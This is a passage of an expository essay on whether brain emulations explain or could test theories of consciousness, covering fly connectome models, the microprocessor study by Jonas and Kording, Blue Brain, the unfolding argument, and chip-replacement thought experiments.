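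Realistic walking would be poor evidence that a brain model is accurate. Neuroscientists have made a virtual fly walk realistically using the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in place of a fly's brain. They connected signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for using them. The ability to walk came from training the artificial network, which would probably have worked just as well with a random network in place of the worm's connectome.

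The virtual fly matched a fly's behaviour without emulating its nervous system. It moved as a fly does, but a model of a worm's neurons controlled it, so silencing one of those neurons would reveal nothing about flies.

### The new connectomes and the flies that play games

Eon's fly needed borrowed controllers partly because its connectome covered only the brain. It left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of our spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry that moves the legs and wings. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of the brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than one command centre in the brain, often control what the fly does.

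*5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a second map of this kind on 3 September. Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their partners made the map, which shows the whole central nervous system of one male fly, with about 166,700 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, had described it the year before. Within days of the announcement, programmers had connected the map to the video games *Doom*, *Super Mario 64*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*.

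In the *Doom* project, Alex Wormuth converted each frame of the game into signals for the simulated eyes and used the resulting activity to move, turn and shoot. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons, which changed the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that real flies use for learning. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, treats projects like this as validating the map's usefulness, because a mapped brain had taken in arbitrary data and produced working decisions. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, a report on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, Wormuth was more cautious, warning that he had no evidence that the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of whether it could be conditioned at all.

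Mineault looked at the source code where he could find it and concluded that most of the projects don't show a full loop from sensation to action. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained so heavily on one piece of music that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the controller could learn the game largely without the connectome's help. Others had changed the connectome's own connections through training, so it was no longer the fly's connectome.

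The programmer could easily test whether the connectome contributes anything to a game by shuffling its connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, then retraining the controller and seeing whether the score drops. Blanking the screen would show whether the virtual fly was using its eyes.

The complete maps should still make better models possible, because they connect sensory neurons to the neurons that move the body. In *Beyond the Hype*, a researcher who studies the circuits for a fly's front legs writes that nobody has yet worked out how the brain, nerve cord and motor circuits together produce the behaviour of the whole animal.

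### What the models leave out

Biologists know of many features of living flies that these models omit or simplify. Whether an omission matters depends partly on what someone thinks a mind is:

| Omission | What the models do instead | Who thinks it matters, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of individual synapses | Estimate them from the number of synapses | Functionalists, because the strengths are part of how neurons affect one another |
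| Electrical properties of individual cells | Treat all neurons, or all neurons of one type, as identical | Functionalists, and supporters of IIT who want to calculate a brain's Φ from a model of it |
| Neuromodulators and hormones | Leave them out, or treat a substance like dopamine as simple excitation | Functionalists, for their effects on activity, and Seth, for their part in keeping a body alive |
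| Plasticity, the change in synapses with experience | Keep the connections fixed while the model runs | Illusionists such as Dennett, because being aware of something includes being able to remember it later |
| Metabolism | Nothing | Biological naturalists, who think that experience may require a living system |
| A physical network wired like the brain | Run the model on an ordinary computer | Supporters of IIT, because they apply the theory to the hardware |

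Researchers can test whether the biological details in the table improve a model's predictions. Usnea's neuropeptides almost certainly would. It also matters whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits other neurons, although it sometimes excites them in flies. When they made glutamate excitatory throughout the model, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. By contrast, making every synapse 30 per cent stronger or weaker reduced overall accuracy by only a few percentage points.

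A functionalist can see each of these improvements as a step towards a simulation with a mind, but Seth and Tononi can see them only as better neuroscience.

None of these studies measured experience in the fly or the model. Shiu and colleagues predicted which cells respond to sugar and whether the fly extends its proboscis, and they could check both predictions without knowing whether sugar tastes of anything to a fly. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, doubts that anyone has a theory of consciousness good enough to justify trusting a measurement of experience. She says that even if a measure worked for human brains, it might not work for machines.

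The games did prompt one question about experience. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who worried that people were torturing the virtual fly, and Wormuth's program does deliver pulses that he treats as punishment. A biological naturalist would say that nothing alive is there to suffer, and a supporter of IIT would say that the answer depends on the computer's circuits rather than the program they run. A functionalist can't dismiss the worry so quickly, but has good reason to doubt it in this case. The model omits much of the organisation of a fly's brain, and no one has shown that the pulses change its behaviour the way punishment changes a real fly's.

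## Whether a complete working model explains what it models

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that many scientists want to emulate a brain to learn how perception, memory and decisions arise from circuits of neurons. But a laboratory could copy a person's brain from a scan without learning how that person's memory works, just as someone can photocopy a mathematical proof without understanding it.

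For some purposes this wouldn't matter. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, suggested that researchers could use a working brain emulation to test new drugs. If the emulation is accurate, they only need to see what each drug does to it. But to explain Anna's memory, they would have to say what her cells are doing and how that lets her remember.

We can't easily test whether neuroscientists could use their usual methods to explain a brain by studying a working copy of it, because nobody understands brains well enough to judge whether the explanation is correct. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by trying the methods on a computer chip, which engineers already understand.

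### A chip with a complete wiring map

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical one. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are switches that turn one another on and off. The team used this map to write a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

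The simulated chip can run the early video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours. They studied the chip while each game started up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games.

The researchers had advantages that nobody studying a brain has. They could record every transistor, break any one of them and repeat the same run exactly. The chip also has only one kind of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

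Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers. A decoder switches on the circuits for that instruction, an adder adds the numbers, and the processor stores the result and reads the next instruction. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

### The *Donkey Kong* transistors

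Just as Shiu and colleagues silenced one neuron at a time in their fly model, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first picture:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

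(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.)

The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that all sorts of programs use, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that they were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

A fault in an adder could stop only one game, as an invented example shows. The adder adds binary numbers column by column from the right, and carries a 1 to the next column when both digits are 1. Suppose a fault stops it from carrying a 1 from the rightmost column. It now adds 3 and 1 (11 + 01) and gets 2 (10) instead of 4. But it still adds 4 and 2 correctly (100 + 010 = 110), because that sum needs no carry. If *Donkey Kong* has to add 3 and 1 as it starts, and the other games never need a carry from that column, the fault stops only *Donkey Kong*.

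The researchers could make the same mistake when they silence cells in Anna's emulation to find out why it calls the red of a tomato indescribable. If silencing one group of cells stopped only that remark, they might decide that they had found her brain's model of its own seeing. But the cells might do some general job that the remark requires, and the researchers would have to test many other remarks and tasks to find out.

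Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods, including a test for tuning. Neuroscientists say that a cell is tuned to brightness if it fires more at some levels of brightness than at others. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found that a few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last dot on the screen. Yet none of the five they gave as examples has a direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because the picture changes from one stage of a game to the next.

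They also averaged the activity within regions of the chip and found rhythms much like those in recordings from brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

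Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These findings were true, but no one could have learned from them that the chip carries out instructions or adds numbers.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, which works more slowly, does far more at once and has no designer. Their task was also harder because they studied only the start of three complicated programs. As they point out, they would have learned more from breaking transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. Shiu and colleagues came closer to this when they traced the fly's response to sugar. These methods can therefore fail even with perfect data, but the chip study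 doesn't show that they always will.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that we can understand a system such as the brain at three levels. Jonas and Kording use his distinction, which applies easily to the chip's adder:

| Level | Question | Answer for the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does it solve? | Finding the sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What procedure does it follow? | Write the numbers in binary, add each column from the right and carry where necessary |
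| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the procedure? | Transistors connected to form logic gates |

An answer at one level doesn't determine the answers at the others. A child can find the same sum by a different procedure, such as counting on her fingers. A student with a pencil can follow the adder's procedure without transistors.

Jonas and Kording knew that the chip ran games and had complete data on its implementation, but their analyses failed to show what each circuit computes and by what procedure. If they hadn't already known about adders, they would have had no reason to look for one. They say better theories would most obviously have helped. For a chip, those theories come from arithmetic and engineering. Anna's researchers have no designer to ask, and the number of possible theories about her brain is enormous.

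### The dispute over large simulations

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how much they could learn by building large simulations. The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram led in Lausanne, set out to reconstruct brain tissue in a computer from its cells up. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* quotes its aim as "ultimately, to study the steps involved in the emergence of biological intelligence". The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Union project, then aimed to simulate a whole human brain.

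The two projects later diverged. Jirsa (2021), one of the Human Brain Project's leaders, writes in *Say What Was Not Said* that the project aimed to bring neuroscience and medicine together with technology, a much broader aim than Markram's. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, by a member of a rival project in Shanghai, states that the original effort "quickly fell apart". The paper counts a much coarser model, with a set of equations for each brain region, among the Human Brain Project's greatest successes. French hospitals have tested this model for treating epilepsy.

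Blue Brain's best-known result is a model of a piece of rat cortex with a volume of about 0.29 cubic millimetres. It comes from the area that receives sensations from the hind limb. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, describe how they built it:

1. They recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats, and made digital copies of the shapes of 1,009 of them.
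2. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, and into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour together.
3. They placed about 31,000 neurons in a virtual block of tissue, using varied copies of the shapes they had.
4. They let neurons connect where their branches overlapped, within limits taken from real tissue. This produced about 8 million connections with about 37 million synapses.

The researchers never mapped the wiring of any particular rat, so the model represents a typical piece of cortex. Its simulations reproduced results from a range of earlier experiments on slices and living animals, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to fit them. The simulated tissue could also switch sharply between synchronized and unsynchronized firing. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) report on a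 successor with about 4.2 million neurons.

Supporters of this approach think building the model is itself a way of understanding the brain. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* claims that a dense digital reconstruction "in itself forms a unifying theory of brain structure and function". They reason that nobody can measure every synapse, so modellers have to find principles that predict the missing ones. Markram's rule for connecting overlapping branches is one such principle, and it explains something about how cortex is put together. But it belongs to Marr's level of implementation, so someone could know the rule without knowing what cortex computes, just as an engineer could know every rule for laying out the wires on a chip without knowing that the chip adds numbers.

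Critics doubted that realistic activity showed much about function. *How Blue is the Sky?* argues that passing through states like those of real circuits doesn't show that Blue Brain's model reproduces "meaningful functional states". The chip supports this criticism because it has rhythms like a brain's but does nothing that a brain does. Similar rhythms are therefore weak evidence that a model does what cortex does. Dharmendra Modha also worked on large simulations, and he and his colleagues didn't expect cognition to emerge spontaneously from one. They saw a simulation as a place to try out theories.

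Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, questions whether simulations allow "virtual experiments". Physicists simulate a nuclear explosion because they want to know its large-scale effects and can't easily set one off. An animal's large-scale behaviour is easy to observe. Neuroscientists instead simulate a brain to study its fine details, many of which nobody had measured when they built the model. They can trust the results only if the measurements they did have were enough to determine those details. This is a serious worry, though Markram and colleagues answered part of it by checking their reconstruction against data they hadn't used to build it.

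*Flagship Afterthoughts* asks how far, if at all, a "digital facsimile" of the brain advances our knowledge of the mind, and calls for more targeted experiments on real brains.

Another defence of large simulations, which is easier to accept, is that researchers can learn from the differences between models. Neuroscience News' *The scientific case for brain simulations* reports that scientists from the Human Brain Project proposed using simulators to run many rival models, at different levels of detail, and comparing each one with experiments. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that detailed modelling of specific brain areas was "still in its infancy". In *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, researchers simulated part of Blue Brain's newer model with two wiring patterns to study how cortex produces an electrical signal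 when a rat's whisker is flicked.

### Having a model in the computer and having one in mind

For *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, Cashin-Garbutt (2022) asked nine neuroscientists what they would count as understanding the brain. One proposed test was whether we can build one. This is a good test if the builders work from their own theory of what each part is for, but a laboratory that copied Anna's brain from a scan could pass it without any such theory.

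The neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers both worked on the Human Brain Project. In *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014), they discuss what we should expect a brain simulation to achieve. Segerdahl (2014) notes on an ethics blog that one of their questions is whether being able to simulate a brain function means that you understand it.

According to *Brain simulation raises questions*, Uppsala University's summary of its paper, many scientists take understanding a system to mean having a mental model that lets them predict how it would behave under different conditions. Neuroscientists currently have such models for only a few basic brain functions.

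By this standard, the simulated chip doesn't give its users understanding. They can predict the effect of any fault, but only by running the simulation, transistor by transistor, for each new case. A student who knows how the adder carries can say without a simulation that a certain fault will spoil 3 + 1 but not 4 + 2. She can say the same about a processor she has never seen, as long as it adds in the same way. Anna's researchers would be in the same position as the simulator's users until they had worked out general rules for what her circuits do.

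Evers also argues that a realistic simulation has to represent an "experienced brain", one shaped by a body, other people and a particular history. The chip shows why this matters for explanation as well as accuracy. The same transistors run all three games, and the program in memory makes one of them *Donkey Kong*. Anna's emulation would contain the changes her childhood made to her synapses. But the researchers would probably need to know something about the kitchen to recognise some of those changes as her memory of it.

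### The mill and the adder

Jonas and Kording came about as close as anyone has to visiting Leibniz's mill. They had an enlarged picture of the whole machine, and they could break its parts as well as look at them. They found switches turning other switches on and off, but nothing that explained why a game appeared on the screen. Yet everyone agrees that the switches produce the game. This supports Churchland's reply to Leibniz, because it shows in a real machine that failing to see a function among the parts is weak evidence that the parts don't produce it.

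Someone on Leibniz's side can answer that the chip stops being mysterious once we know the theory. We can then derive what it does from its parts. For example, a NAND gate gives 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. Five of these gates are enough to add two binary digits, $a$ and $b$:

$$n = \text{NAND}(a,b)$$
$$\text{sum} = \text{NAND}\bigl(\text{NAND}(a,n),\ \text{NAND}(b,n)\bigr)$$
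$$\text{carry} = \text{NAND}(n,n)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $n$ | Carry | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 (binary 10) |

Working through the table fully explains why this circuit adds. Engineers can continue in the same way from single digits to whole numbers, then instructions, and finally a game.

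Nobody has derived an experience from the activity of neurons in this way. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, are hopeful about simulating the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies being conscious. They think it could help doctors treat patients in a coma or vegetative state. But they expect such a model to simulate perception "not as an experience, but as a cerebral dynamics", and think the gap between the two will be hard to bridge.

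The two cases do differ, because adding only requires giving the right outputs for the inputs. The derivation was therefore complete once it had produced the right table. Functionalists and Levine disagree about whether a full account of the causes and effects of Anna's toothache would be enough to explain it. We can't settle that disagreement by looking at the chip, because an account of that kind would leave out nothing about how the chip adds.

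The chip is a better precedent for perception in Leibniz's own sense, which need not feel like anything. Explaining how Anna's emulation represents her kitchen would do for its simulated cells what the table does for the gates.

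## Whether any result from a simulation could favour one position over another

Functionalists and biological naturalists can each describe whatever Anna's emulation does in their own terms, but that doesn't test either theory. If the emulation complains of a headache, for example, the complaint doesn't favour either theory, because both lead us to expect it.

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change our minds. If $F$ is functionalism, $N$ is biological naturalism and $R$ is the result, then

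$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(N \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid N)}$$

The left side is how many times more probable functionalism is than naturalism once we know the result. It equals the same ratio before the result, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if functionalism is true than if naturalism is true.

A visitor to the laboratory might think functionalism and naturalism equally likely. She knows that software can go wrong, so she gives the complaint about the headache a 90 per cent chance whichever theory is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so neither that complaint nor a thousand more like it would change her view.

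Now suppose she wonders about something else, whether a complete wiring map and simple integrate-and-fire neurons are enough to reproduce Anna's behaviour. She again starts at 50 per cent. The researchers build such a model, and it doesn't recognise Anna's mother. If the wiring is enough, she would give this failure a 20 per cent chance, since the scan might have gone wrong. If the wiring isn't enough, she would give it 90 per cent. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, and her confidence that the wiring is enough drops to 18 per cent. If another team fails with a different scanner and different software, it drops to about 5 per cent. (If both teams used the same faulty software, the other team's failure would add very little.)

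### Five positions and four results

Headaches might just be a badly chosen example. The table therefore sets out what each position would lead us to expect from four possible results:

| Position | The emulation behaves like Anna | It says it is conscious | Its inner activity matches hers | It fails despite complete wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | Expected, because minds never move bodies | Expected, whether or not the machine has a soul | Expected | The model lacks some mechanism |
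| Biological naturalism | Expected if the model has enough detail | Expected, but false | Expected if the model has enough detail | Perhaps slightly more expected than on the other positions |
| Functionalism | Expected if the model has the right organisation | Expected, and true | Expected if the model has the right organisation | The model has the wrong organisation |
| IIT | Expected if the model has enough detail | Expected, but false on an ordinary computer | Expected in the simulated neurons, though not in the hardware | The model lacks some causes |
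| Illusionism | Expected if the model has the right functions | Expected, and mistaken in the way Anna is | Expected if the model has the right functions | The model lacks some function |

The positions agree that the emulation would say it is conscious, but differ most on whether that statement would be true. Under IIT, whether it is true depends on the causal structure of the hardware, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, but the emulation would say the same thing on any machine.

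A simulation whose inner activity matched a brain's would be impressive, but nobody can yet fully check for such a match. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Even a complete match would not favour one position over another. IIT's supporters expect the hardware to differ from a brain, but so does everyone else, because the circuit diagram shows that a processor isn't wired like one.

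The probabilities might differ only in the last column. Seth thinks a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from the work of keeping itself alive, so he has a reason to expect simple models to fail. If a naturalist gave failure a 90 per cent chance and a functionalist gave it 80, a failure would raise our visitor's confidence in naturalism from 50 per cent to about 53. Even that small shift disappears if the functionalist also thinks the relevant organisation includes a lot of chemistry.

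A failure is much more informative about the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mismatch with the living brain may come from missing structure, too few measurements of activity or poor modelling choices. Electron microscope images, for example, show very little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. If researchers ruled out ordinary mistakes and the emulation kept failing, we should conclude that the level they modelled is not enough. If they then added receptors, neuropeptides and glial cells and it still failed, we should start to doubt that any practical level is enough. But this wouldn't refute functionalism, which is about systems that share Anna's organisation, because an emulation that keeps failing presumably doesn't share it.

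A successful simulation would be compatible with all five positions in the table. It would count heavily against Descartes's view, which is not in the table, that an immaterial mind changes what the brain does. Someone who gave success a 5 per cent chance on Descartes's view and a 50 per cent chance on functionalism should, after a success, multiply the odds of functionalism against Descartes's view by ten. Success would not change the odds between functionalism and naturalism.

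### The unfolding argument

In 2019, critics of IIT turned the problem about reports into a formal argument. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, compared recurrent networks, which contain loops, with feedforward networks, in which signals travel only one way. Their reasoning runs:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that depend on people's reports.
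2. For every recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what we are trying to discover.
5. So a theory that makes consciousness depend on loops is false if the feedforward network can be conscious, and beyond the reach of science if its supporters insist that it isn't.

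Step 2 comes from mathematical theorems. With enough units, both recurrent and feedforward networks can approximate any function as closely as we like. The critics call converting a recurrent network into a feedforward one "unfolding".

The argument also applies to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Lamme thinks the first sweep of signals forward from the eyes is unconscious, and that experience begins when higher visual areas send signals back. When someone sees a figure against a background, activity in early visual cortex rises after about a tenth of a second. The rise is missing if another image masks the figure or if the subject is under anaesthesia. Doerig and colleagues reply that a feedforward network could give the same reports about the figures without sending any signals back.

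They also show how to give a network as much φ, IIT's measure of integration, as we like without changing what it does. Suppose a feedforward network computes a function $F$ in two stages, $f_\alpha$ and then $f_\beta$. Between the stages, we insert a recurrent device with a very high φ, which scrambles the signal by some reversible function $g$, and then a feedforward network that unscrambles it:

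$$F = f_\beta \circ f_\alpha = f_\beta \circ g^{-1} \circ g \circ f_\alpha$$

The outputs stay the same, but according to IIT the network now contains something highly conscious. We could choose a device whose causal structure IIT identifies with the smell of ham. The network would then report that it was looking at a picture of a cat while, if the theory is right, it was smelling ham.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to confirm IIT by questioning machines. The network will mention the cat whether or not IIT is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The problem less clearly extends to experiments on people, in whom φ and reports do seem to change together. Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may be a good marker of human consciousness, but suggest that waking brains may be highly integrated because integration is efficient, not because consciousness consists in it. A feedforward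 network usually needs many more neurons to do the same job, and a brain has to fit inside a skull.

Doerig and colleagues think that functionalist theories avoid this problem. Their example is global workspace theory, on which we are conscious of something when a brain-wide network broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. They sketch a feedforward version in which each layer copies its contents to the next and any other system can read them on the way. On their reading, the theory implies the same conclusion about consciousness for the recurrent and feedforward versions, so there is no mismatch to explain.

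### Every theory that looks inside

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the trouble is much more general. They divide the data from an experiment $o$ into internal data, such as a brain scan, and reports. A theory uses the internal data to predict an experience, $\text{pred}(o)$, while the experimenter infers an experience from the reports, $\text{inf}(o)$. There is a mismatch when the inferred experience is not among those the theory allows:

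$$\text{inf}(o) \notin \text{pred}(o)$$

Anna's headache provides an example:

| | Anna's brain | Her emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Headache | Headache |
| What researchers infer from the report | Headache | Headache |
| What IIT predicts | Headache | Almost no experience |
| What behaviourism predicts | Headache | Headache |

IIT has a mismatch in the right-hand column, and biological naturalism would have the same one. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a mismatch is always possible when the internal data can change while the reports stay the same. They conclude that, in that case, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

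Behaviourism identifies being conscious with behaving in certain ways. Its predictions always match the reports used to check them, because it makes the predictions from those same reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory of this kind is either already false or impossible to test. They suggest that Dennett's account of consciousness as "fame in the brain" and some versions of global workspace theory may be theories of this kind.

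*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that functionalists can't avoid both problems by looking at the program a system runs as well as its outputs. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. Suppose a functionalist says that Anna's emulation is conscious because of the program it runs. If the shortest program with the same outputs isn't conscious, there is a mismatch. If every program with those outputs is conscious, then the details of the emulation's program make no difference, and the theory is about behaviour.

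Physicists can usually check a theory's prediction with an independent measurement. Kleiner and Hoel give the example of a theory that relates temperature to the motion of molecules, where the motion can be measured in one way and the temperature in another, with a thermometer. No instrument measures experience, so researchers rely on reports. But a report is also something the physical system does, so the same brain or computer produces both the internal data behind the prediction and the evidence meant to check it.

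However, the claim that these theories are already false seems too strong. The mismatch refutes IIT only if the emulation's complaint is good evidence that it has a headache. It would be good evidence if the emulation were less likely to complain without one. But the engineers built it to say what Anna would say, and if IIT is right, it will do so without feeling anything. So the complaint neither refutes nor supports IIT.

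### Whose reports can we trust?

IIT's defenders make a similar point. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Larissa Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. A healthy adult can check her reports against what she experiences, but the system that replaces her may have no experience to check against. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises another defence of IIT. According to that defence, it is fair to give a human more credit than a black box with the same outputs, because we know something about what is inside the human.

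In a seminar abstract, Marius Usher (2021) uses Block's machine to defend a related view. He argues that a feedforward network's humanlike responses in a consciousness experiment are not enough to convince us that it has the same mental states as a recurrent one. Anyone who thinks Block's machine is unintelligent already accepts that good answers can come from the wrong kind of process.

Kleiner and Hoel rejected the suggestion that only human reports should count, because it would mean that the behaviour of other species tells us nothing. We would have to believe a theory that octopuses feel nothing, even if an octopus writhed when someone injured it. But we can trust behaviour to different degrees. An octopus has nerves that evolved from the same beginnings as ours, and nobody built it to imitate a creature in pain, so its writhing is some evidence of pain, unlike the same movements in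 a puppet.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) raise a harder objection in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if IIT is true, what a system reports can differ completely from what it experiences, so we can't trust reports about experience. Yet IIT takes its axioms from such reports. They conclude that anyone who accepts the theory has to reject its foundations.

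Tononi and his readers can each still appeal directly to their own experience, but emulations of them would claim to have done the same.

### Brains that keep changing

The more recent replies concern learning. Unfolding produces a network with fixed connections, whereas Anna's synapses change all the time. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a 2025 preprint, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (who helped devise the unfolding argument) prove that an unfolded network is not equivalent to one with rapid plasticity. According to Closer To Truth, their result shows that no fixed feedforward network can match a plastic recurrent one indefinitely, because the plastic network keeps modifying itself in ways the fixed one can't reproduce.

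The result matters, but it applies only "over unlimited time". Block's tape has no plasticity either, yet it can appear to learn the interrogator's name in a conversation of up to an hour. Every experiment ends, so a large enough fixed network could, in principle, give the right answers throughout. Usher has a different doubt about the equivalence. According to the abstract on the seminar-listing site World Wide, he thinks it may hold only for static functions from inputs to outputs, and not for patterns of activity over time.

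Hoel's main target is present language models, whose connections don't change while people use them. He argues that no testable theory could count these models as conscious, because a lookup table could replace them without changing their answers. He proposes that theories of human consciousness should be about continual learning, which he thinks offers a way out of his own dilemma. The blogger jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof works only if we assume that both illusionism and the kind of dualism in which the mind acts on the body are false.

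A copy of Anna's brain with every connection fixed, as in the fly models, would fail Hoel's condition because it lacks plasticity. But the researchers could include the rules by which her synapses change, and the emulation would then keep learning as she does. A naturalist would still deny that it felt anything, and it would still give the same reports as Anna. Plasticity may therefore help us distinguish a brain from a lookup table, but not from a good emulation.

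Kanai and Ma compare systems by intervening on them. This distinguishes a looped network from its unfolded equivalent, but it does not show whether the difference matters for experience.

### Replacing part of a person

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a chip test that relies on a human's reports, since we may not be able to trust a machine's. Surgeons replace a part of someone's brain that supports consciousness with a silicon chip, while she stays awake and tells them about any change in her experience. If she loses some of it, this kind of chip may be unable to support experience. If she doesn't, we have a reason to think that chips can.

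Doerig and colleagues describe a very similar operation for a different purpose. They replace the areas of the brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that receives and sends out the same spikes those areas did, so the rest of the brain is unaffected. After the operation, the patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears, because every cell involved in saying so gets the same signals as before.

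So a good chip can't settle the question. Suppose Anna has the operation and reports that the rain sounds the same as before. A functionalist would expect this report because they think she still hears the rain. A naturalist who thinks she no longer hears it would expect it too, since her speech areas receive the same signals. Chalmers would point out that, on the naturalist's view, Anna is badly wrong about her own experience, as in his fading qualia argument, but he and the naturalist disagree about whether people can be that wrong.

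If Anna compares the sound of the rain today with her memory of how it sounded last week, she will judge that nothing has changed, because the cells that make the comparison are also getting the same signals as before. She is therefore in no better position than the surgeons to tell whether her experience has changed, unless she has some way of knowing it that makes no difference to what her brain does.

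A bad chip isn't much more useful. If Anna says that the rain has gone silent, the engineers will check the chip's output and presumably find it sending the wrong signals. Schneider recognises that one failure might only show that this particular chip was badly made, and she would take the failure of many different chips over many years more seriously. Those failures would be evidence that silicon can't send the right signals, but experience might need something more than the right signals, or something else.

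It would be astonishing if Anna reported a loss even though the chip was sending precisely what the missing cells would have sent. Functionalists who think that only spikes matter would have to give up that claim. But naturalists and supporters of IIT don't expect this result either, because they also think that her speech depends on the signals her neurons receive. Everyone would look for an influence that the engineers had missed, such as a chemical that spreads between cells. Once they found it, they could try to build a chip that supplied it, and all sides would again expect Anna to report no loss.

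David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call this an "audience problem". The people who most need convincing, those who doubt that chips can support experience, have just as much reason to doubt the word of somebody whose brain is partly chips. A report settles little by itself. Cochlear implants, for example, replace part of the inner ear, and their users say that they hear, but nobody takes this as proof that silicon is conscious, because nobody thought that the experience of sound took place in the inner ear.

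### Joining a hemisphere to a machine

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist, proposes a more ambitious version in *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022). Each hemisphere receives detailed signals from only one half of the visual field, yet we see a single scene. A thick bundle of fibres, the corpus callosum, joins the hemispheres. When surgeons cut it to control severe epilepsy, some patients behave in experiments as though each hemisphere had its own view of the world.

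Watanabe proposes connecting one living hemisphere to a machine that does the work of the other, with electrodes replacing the fibres between them. Suppose Anna's left hemisphere, which controls her speech and handles her view of the right half of the room, is joined to a machine that handles her view of the left half. If she sees the whole room as one scene, Watanabe argues, the machine must be contributing experience of its own. Her living hemisphere lacks the detailed information about the left half of the room that it would need to produce that part of the scene.

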